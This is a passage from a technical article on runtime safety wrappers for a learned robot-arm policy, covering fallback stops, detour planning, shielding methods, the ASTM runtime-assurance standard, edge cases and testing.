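Pre-VLA's training labels come from a network that estimates future reward, with a penalty for chunks that came shortly before a failure. A "valid" chunk is therefore one that looks promising, so Pre-VLA isn't a safety wrapper in the sense used here. The paper reports no collision rates, and the checker skips the first 20 time steps of every run.

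Repeated attempts also give a learned checker more chances to wrongly accept a motion. On the test set, Pre-VLA passed 2 percent of invalid chunks. If the policy generates five invalid chunks and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10 percent. Extra attempts add no such risk with a geometric check that never falsely accepts a motion.

#### When every sample makes the same mistake

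If each new chunk has a probability p of passing, the chance that at least one of n passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, at least one of five passes 83 percent of the time. With p = 0.01, that falls to 5 percent, and the wrapper needs 100 attempts on average, which takes ten seconds even at a tenth of a second each.

In front of the laptop, p may be close to zero, because all the samples come from the same network and the same image. If no demonstration contained a detour, the random noise changes the details of the reach but not its direction. Sampling again does not help at all if the policy always returns the same chunk for the same observation.

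When all five chunks fail, Pre-VLA runs the one with the highest score. A wrapper that has to keep the arm out of a zone must run its stored stop instead, because even the highest-scoring chunk is unsafe. Once the arm is at rest, the policy can make more attempts without danger from the fixed zone, but after a set number of failures the wrapper needs a method that doesn't depend on the policy.

### Planning a path around the obstacle

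A conventional motion planner can supply that method. It takes the zones, the model of the arm and a goal configuration, and searches for a path without using the policy's output. It can therefore back the gripper out of the corner.

The simplified arm can reach the rack by passing between the base and the laptop. The gripper backs away from the lamp, then the arm folds until the gripper is 0.30 metres from the vertical axis through the base, at a height of 0.25 metres. The upper arm is then almost vertical, with the elbow about 0.70 metres above the table. The base turns left to 50 degrees, and the arm extends again. The nearest corner of the laptop zone is 0.41 metres from the axis, so a forearm with a radius of 6 cm clears it by about 5 cm during the turn. A mug that sticks out towards the laptop reduces that gap.

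RRT-Connect, the planner that Xie and Alanwar used for comparison, would look for such a path by growing two trees of configurations, one from the start and one from the goal. It picks a random configuration, finds the nearest one in the first tree and extends the tree a short way towards the random configuration if that step is collision-free. It then tries to extend the second tree to the new configuration and swaps the roles of the trees. When the trees meet, they form a path. The random detours make this path longer than necessary, so the software looks for shortcuts.

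Planning time is hard to bound. Merkt and colleagues' optimiser needed up to 1.8 seconds to get an arm past one thin obstacle. A random search may take much longer in a narrow passage, and if no path exists, it runs until its time limit without proving that there is none. The planner should therefore start only when the arm is at rest or already following a verified stop, so that slow planning delays the mug without endangering the laptop.

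The wrapper also has to test the planner's path with the same continuous check it uses on the policy's chunks. Only 45 percent of RRT-Connect's runs passed Xie and Alanwar's certificate after smoothing, although the planner had tested sample points along every path. Smoothing takes shortcuts that pull a path close to the corners of obstacles, where sampled tests miss the most collisions. Enlarging the zones by a centimetre or two during planning makes the finished path more likely to pass, but it closes some narrow gaps. If the mug is full, the planner also needs limits on tilt and acceleration.

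The detour can end at a safe waypoint beyond the laptop, where the policy takes over again, instead of going all the way to the rack. A pose from the demonstrations is a good choice because the policy has learned how to continue from there. If the waypoint is far from anything in the demonstrations, the policy may steer the arm straight back towards the laptop.

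## Choosing among fallbacks and running them within one control cycle

Checking a braking motion can take less than a millisecond, while planning a detour can take half a second, during which a gripper moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre. The wrapper therefore has to have a verified stop ready from the start and use the remaining time to look for a better fallback.

### The complete wrapper

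The wrapper below stores one verified motion, `plan`, which always ends with the arm at rest. A motor loop sends the next piece of `plan` every 4 milliseconds and never waits for anything. A separate checker tries to find a better plan before the next piece is due.

```
plan = stay_still              # at rest, outside every zone

motor loop, every 4 ms:
    if candidate exists and starts at this tick:
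        plan = candidate
    discard candidate
    send(next 4 ms of plan)

checker, after every tick:
    start = where plan will have taken the arm at the next tick
    world = read_sensors()
    if world is invalid or too old: wait for the next tick
    for source in allowed_sources:     # policy, correction, background
        if source and check can't finish in time: continue
        step = source(start)
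        if step is malformed: continue
        motion = step + braking from the end of step
        if clear(motion, world):
            candidate = motion
            wait for the next tick
    if not clear(plan, world): emergency()
```

The function `clear` is the continuous check with all its margins, and every source must pass it. If nothing passes, the motor loop sends the next piece of the old plan, which is the start of its braking motion, so the arm brakes without a command to do so.

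Suppose the gripper is 106 mm from the laptop zone, moving straight towards it at 1 metre per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 100 mm to stop, ignoring the error margins. The durations below are assumed worst cases.

| Time after the tick | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Motor loop sends a verified piece | Gripper will be 102 mm away at the next tick |
| 0–0.3 ms | Read and validate the sensor data | Valid |
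| 0.3–1.2 ms | Check the policy's next step and its stop | Rejected: the stop would end 2 mm inside the zone |
| 1.2–1.9 ms | Compute a correction | Brake at 2.5 metres per second squared |
| 1.9–2.8 ms | Check the corrected step and its stop | Passes with 0.01 mm to spare |
| 2.8–3.7 ms | Reserved for rechecking the old plan | Not needed |
| 4 ms | Motor loop adopts the corrected plan | |

The correction only delays full braking by one cycle, because the policy is moving the gripper straight toward a flat zone. If the gripper were approaching at an angle, the correction could preserve its sideways motion.

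These durations are plausible for current hardware. The braking wrapper of Römer and colleagues takes 0.20 milliseconds per cycle on average, and the barrier filter they compared it with took 0.64 milliseconds. But they need 5 milliseconds for a new chunk's trajectory, and Jung and colleagues need 420 milliseconds for a plan. Both times are longer than this cycle, so new chunks and detours have to come from a background program that works across many cycles.

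A result computed in the background must start from where the arm will be when the result arrives. While the arm brakes, the plan gives its future positions and speeds, so if a new chunk takes 100 milliseconds to compute, the software can request one that starts where the gripper will have slowed to 0.5 metres per second. As with RAIL, this is difficult if the policy uses camera images, so the simplest solution is to wait 200 milliseconds until the arm stops, then request the chunk.

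### How much of the policy's motion to accept

The code accepts one 4-millisecond step at a time, an approach known as model predictive shielding. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method called gatekeeper. Both test a motion that follows the policy for a while and then switches to a backup. Model predictive shielding tests only a switch at the next update, while gatekeeper tests several switching times, starting with the latest, and commits to the first motion that passes.

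The difference matters when a stop is safe later but not now. Suppose a tray slides along a rail across the table, and the arm has to cross the rail. A stop after the next step would leave the forearm in the tray's way. Model predictive shielding rejects the step, so the arm stops short of the rail and waits. Gatekeeper can accept the motion because following the policy for another 0.3 seconds takes the arm across before the tray arrives. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others.

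This makes no difference around the laptop if the arm brakes along its path, because the path to an early stop is then part of the path to a later one. If the later stop is clear, the early one is too. Committing to a longer motion still helps if a check times out. With 100 milliseconds of policy motion in the plan, the arm can miss 25 checks before it starts to brake. Near people, the longer motion increases the reachable occupancy, because a hand moving at 2 metres per second can go 20 cm further in those 100 milliseconds.

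A later version, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), can choose among the valid candidates by any criterion, such as how much each delays the task. It no longer has to pick the one that switches to the fallback latest. If no candidate is valid, it keeps its current plan.

### Guidance from aviation

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, describes the same arrangement for unmanned aircraft under the name runtime assurance. A safety monitor watches a "complex function", which can be a neural network, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. The standard doesn't cover robot arms, but several of its requirements apply directly to the code above. Exactly one source must supply the output at all times, and the recovery output must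 be available the moment the monitor selects it. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* how to decide where such a system may operate. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer adds it or forbids operation. For the mug arm, this could mean a lower speed limit where the cameras can't see the table.

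The checking software also has to be more trustworthy than the policy. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that requiring only the same level of assurance for both would defeat the purpose of the check. The monitor's inputs have to be more trustworthy too, so if a neural network locates the laptop, the wrapper should compare the network's output with an independent depth measurement.

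### Which fallback for which situation

The best fallback depends mainly on whether the obstacle will leave by itself and whether the robot can safely wait.

| Situation | Immediate response | If the way stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person crosses the path | Slow down or stop along the path | Wait, then ask the person to move |
| A fixed zone lies on the path | Correct the action if the path only clips a corner; otherwise stop | Try a few new chunks, then plan a detour |
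| The path leads through a narrow passage | Slow down | Plan a path with a more detailed model of the arm |
| The robot can't safely stop | Run a verified manoeuvre to a state where it can remain | Stay there and call a person |

Braking is a good fallback when a person blocks the arm's path, because the path is usually clear again within seconds. If the arm steers around the person instead, they may step in the same direction.

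In a narrow passage, slowing down shortens the braking distance and usually reduces the tracking error, so the arm may fit where it didn't before, but it doesn't reduce the camera error. Small corrections work poorly there because pushing the arm away from one wall moves it towards the other. New chunks can work, as they did in Jung and colleagues' run through a narrow gap.

If a robot can't stop safely, every candidate plan has to end with something other than braking. For a drone, for example, a flight to a clear landing spot could replace "braking from the end of step", and the rest of the code would stay the same.

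Chen and Nan provide some evidence that no single fallback is best everywhere. In their large maze, runs ended in collisions 46.3 percent of the time with small corrections alone and 51.0 percent with the recovery controller alone. In the medium maze, the recovery controller did better, at 41.7 percent compared with 46.3 percent for small corrections, though that difference is within the variation between training runs. Using both led to the fewest collisions in each maze, 40.3 percent in the large one and 30.7 percent in the medium one. Because these are learned fallbacks tested in simulated mazes, the results support combining methods more than they support any particular row of the table.

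### Why published comparisons disagree

A barrier filter made the policy fail almost every task in simulations by Römer and colleagues, but raised task success in *VLSA*. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

- **Moving or fixed obstacles.** Römer and colleagues added a ball that kept moving across the table. *VLSA* tested stationary objects and left highly dynamic ones to future work. A barrier filter has to push the arm away from an approaching ball again and again, but it may need to steer past a bottle only once.
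- **Gripper or whole arm.** The *VLSA* filter protects only the gripper. A wrapper that also protects the elbow has to refuse more motions, so it can look worse on task success while preventing more collisions.
- **Joint or Cartesian control.** Cartesian control specifies where the gripper should go, while joint control specifies the angles. In Römer and colleagues' simulations, the change from Cartesian to joint control accounted for the whole drop in average success. Without their extra test with braking switched off, this loss would have looked like the cost of safety.
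- **Who tuned the baseline.** Römer and colleagues set up the barrier filter themselves, following earlier work on food preparation. The constant k alone can change the result, because raising it from 2 to 10 lets the gripper approach a zone five times as fast.

The measured effect on performance also depends on how success is defined. Römer and colleagues write that RAIL, Jung and colleagues' wrapper, notably reduces task performance, while Jung and colleagues stress that hard constraints sometimes improve it. The diffusion policy's results on the can task support both statements, because overall success fell while success without a violation rose. Jung and colleagues also found that the policy versions that gained most were typically not the best ones. An engineer should therefore test the candidates on the actual robot and policy before choosing one.

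### Cases that simple wrappers get wrong

#### The check times out

A check that hasn't finished counts as a rejection. The motor loop must also ignore a result that arrives late, because its motion starts from a state the arm has already left. The test "starts at this tick" rejects these late results.

Some systems have the opposite default. Chen and Nan's guardrail runs the policy's original action if it finds no correction that lowers the estimated risk enough and the danger is too low to trigger the recovery controller. That keeps the task moving, but a wrapper for forbidden zones can't allow an action just because it found no better one.

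#### Empty plans and invalid numbers

If the policy returns an empty list of waypoints, a loop that checks each waypoint finds no collision and accepts the plan. A more dangerous case is not-a-number, the special value a computer stores after an invalid calculation such as 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so the check `if clearance <= 0: reject` accepts the plan. Writing the check as `if not clearance > 0: reject` rejects the plan instead.

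ASTM requires an input manager that checks unassured data before any safety function uses it, looking for problems such as not-a-number values, out-of-range values, damaged messages and data that arrives at the wrong rate. ASTM also requires checks that the data is consistent with known behaviour. For the mug arm, a step should start at the arm's predicted configuration, stay within the joint limits and have times that only increase. If the arm is moving but the image from its wrist camera doesn't change, the camera has probably frozen.

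#### The robot already stands inside a zone

The arm may already be inside a forbidden zone because somebody pushed the laptop under the gripper or an engineer drew a new zone around the arm. Every motion then starts in violation, so an ordinary check rejects them all, including any that would take the arm out of the zone.

Chen and Nan's guardrail partly solves this by allowing any action that doesn't move towards the nearest obstacle. In one task, they calculate the direction from the commanded action instead of the measured velocity, because the arm could otherwise get stuck against a wall. But moving away from the laptop can still lead into the lamp next to it.

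A stricter exit rule can use the signed distance, which is negative inside a zone. For every sphere that starts inside, this distance must rise by at least half the length the sphere travels. All other spheres must stay clear, and the same conditions apply to the braking motion. Suppose the gripper's centre is at y = 0.12, 2 cm inside the laptop zone. Moving 5 cm to the right raises its signed distance from −2 to 3 cm, so the rule permits it. Moving upwards doesn't change the distance for the first 13 cm, so the rule forbids it, although the gripper would eventually come out at the top.

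The arm should leave slowly and with a force limit, because a finger may be hooked behind the screen. If the zone protects a person or the arm is pressing against something, a person should decide how to free it.

#### Two zones overlap

Suppose a second zone, around a notebook, runs from y = 0.00 to y = 0.14 and has the same length and height as the laptop zone. At y = 0.12, the gripper is inside both. Moving right takes it out of the laptop zone but deeper into the notebook zone, and moving left does the reverse. Separate exit rules for the two zones would together forbid both directions.

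The wrapper has to merge the zones and measure the distance to the outside of the combined shape. Taking the smaller of the two signed distances gives a depth of only 2 cm, although the nearest way out is 12 cm to the right. An exit that long through forbidden space is a good reason to call a person. An engineer can set a limit, say 5 cm, on exits the arm may make on its own.

#### The fallback enters a zone

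A stored stop can become unsafe if a supposedly fixed zone moves. If somebody pushes the laptop 5 cm towards the gripper just after the corrected step in the example, the gripper will reach the zone at 0.7 metres per second even under full braking. The last line of the checker detects this.

The function `emergency()` can then search for a stop that swerves, as RAIL does, or brake harder than the normal limits allow. If every option enters the zone, it should choose the one expected to do the least harm, usually the one with the lowest speed at contact. Whatever the outcome, the wrapper should report a fault. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) likewise treats an empty recovery sequence as a sign of a system fault, and ASTM counts any departure from the predefined bounds as a failure of the whole runtime-assurance system.

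### Giving control back to the policy

If the policy resumes as soon as one step passes the check, a few millimetres of camera noise can make the next check fail, so the arm starts and stops repeatedly. ASTM calls this chattering and recommends designing against it. The wrapper can apply a stricter test for resuming than for continuing, for example 25 passes in a row with 2 cm of extra clearance.

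ASTM gives the example of a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent. It returns control only when the aircraft's direction of flight is clear of nearby terrain. The equivalent for the mug arm is to return control to the policy only when its whole next chunk passes the check.

While the arm follows a detour, `allowed_sources` must also exclude the policy. Otherwise, the policy's leftward motion would pass the check once the gripper had backed a few centimetres out of the corner, and the arm would go straight back in. At the end of the detour, the wrapper should discard the old chunk, request a new one from the current position, and limit acceleration and jerk during the switch. ASTM requires that switching sources cause no harmful jolt.

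Recording where each rejection happened is a more reliable way to detect that the arm is stuck than counting consecutive rejections, because a detour or a few accepted steps reset the count. For example, after three stops within 5 cm of each other in 30 seconds, the wrapper could switch from waiting to trying new chunks, and after three more it could start the planner. If the arm returns to the same place after a detour, the planner needs a different end point.

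The wrapper should call a person when the planner fails, a sensor stays invalid, the stored stop has become unsafe, or the arm can't leave a zone by a short exit. In one of Nagarajan and colleagues' examples, a pilot is the second recovery function, after an automatic one, and can take over by moving the controls. Someone in the next room may need minutes to reach the mug arm, so the arm must be in a state where it can wait that long.

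### Testing the wrapper

The main test compares the wrapper's verdicts with those of an independent, finer checker, which doesn't need to be fast. This checker should use the original mesh of the arm and share no code with the wrapper, since a mistake in shared forward kinematics would affect both verdicts equally. The false acceptance rate is the share of colliding motions that the wrapper accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of clear motions that it refuses. The engineer should separately count motions that are clear but violate the required margin, because refusing those is correct.

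Most random motions are too easy to judge, so the test set needs many near misses. If the wrapper accepts none of 3,000 colliding motions, it probably accepts fewer than 0.1 percent of colliding motions of that kind.

Other tests target specific errors:

- **Thin zones.** Place a zone 5 mm thick at random positions across the path. If the waypoints are 150 mm apart, a wrapper that tests only waypoints will accept 29 out of 30 crossings.
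- **Corners.** Send the gripper diagonally past the edge of a box, and swing a long tray whose centre stays still.
- **Delay.** Hold back camera images by a known time. If the margin allows for 100 milliseconds, the wrapper must reject an image that is 150 milliseconds old. A delay before the image gets its time stamp shows whether the stamp records when the camera took the image or only when the image arrived.
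- **Faults.** Send empty chunks, not-a-number values and frozen images, let the checker overrun, and draw a zone around the arm.

Chen and Nan ran two unusual tests of their learned guardrail. When they added a narrow wall that was absent from the training maze, the guardrail reduced the share of runs with a collision from 70 to 44 percent. When they forced the robot towards danger for five steps, it reduced the share from 78 to 66 percent. A geometric wrapper that knows where the wall is, however, should have no collisions in the first test. Their experiments were all simulated and didn't include sensor or motor delays.

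The final report should give task success separately from safe success, which is the share of runs that complete the task without any violation. In Chen and Nan's medium maze, the guardrail raised safe success from 41.3 to 70.3 percent, while task success barely changed, from 94.0 to 94.3 percent. Reporting only task success would hide that improvement. The collision rate alone would also be misleading, because an arm that never moves has no collisions with fixed objects.
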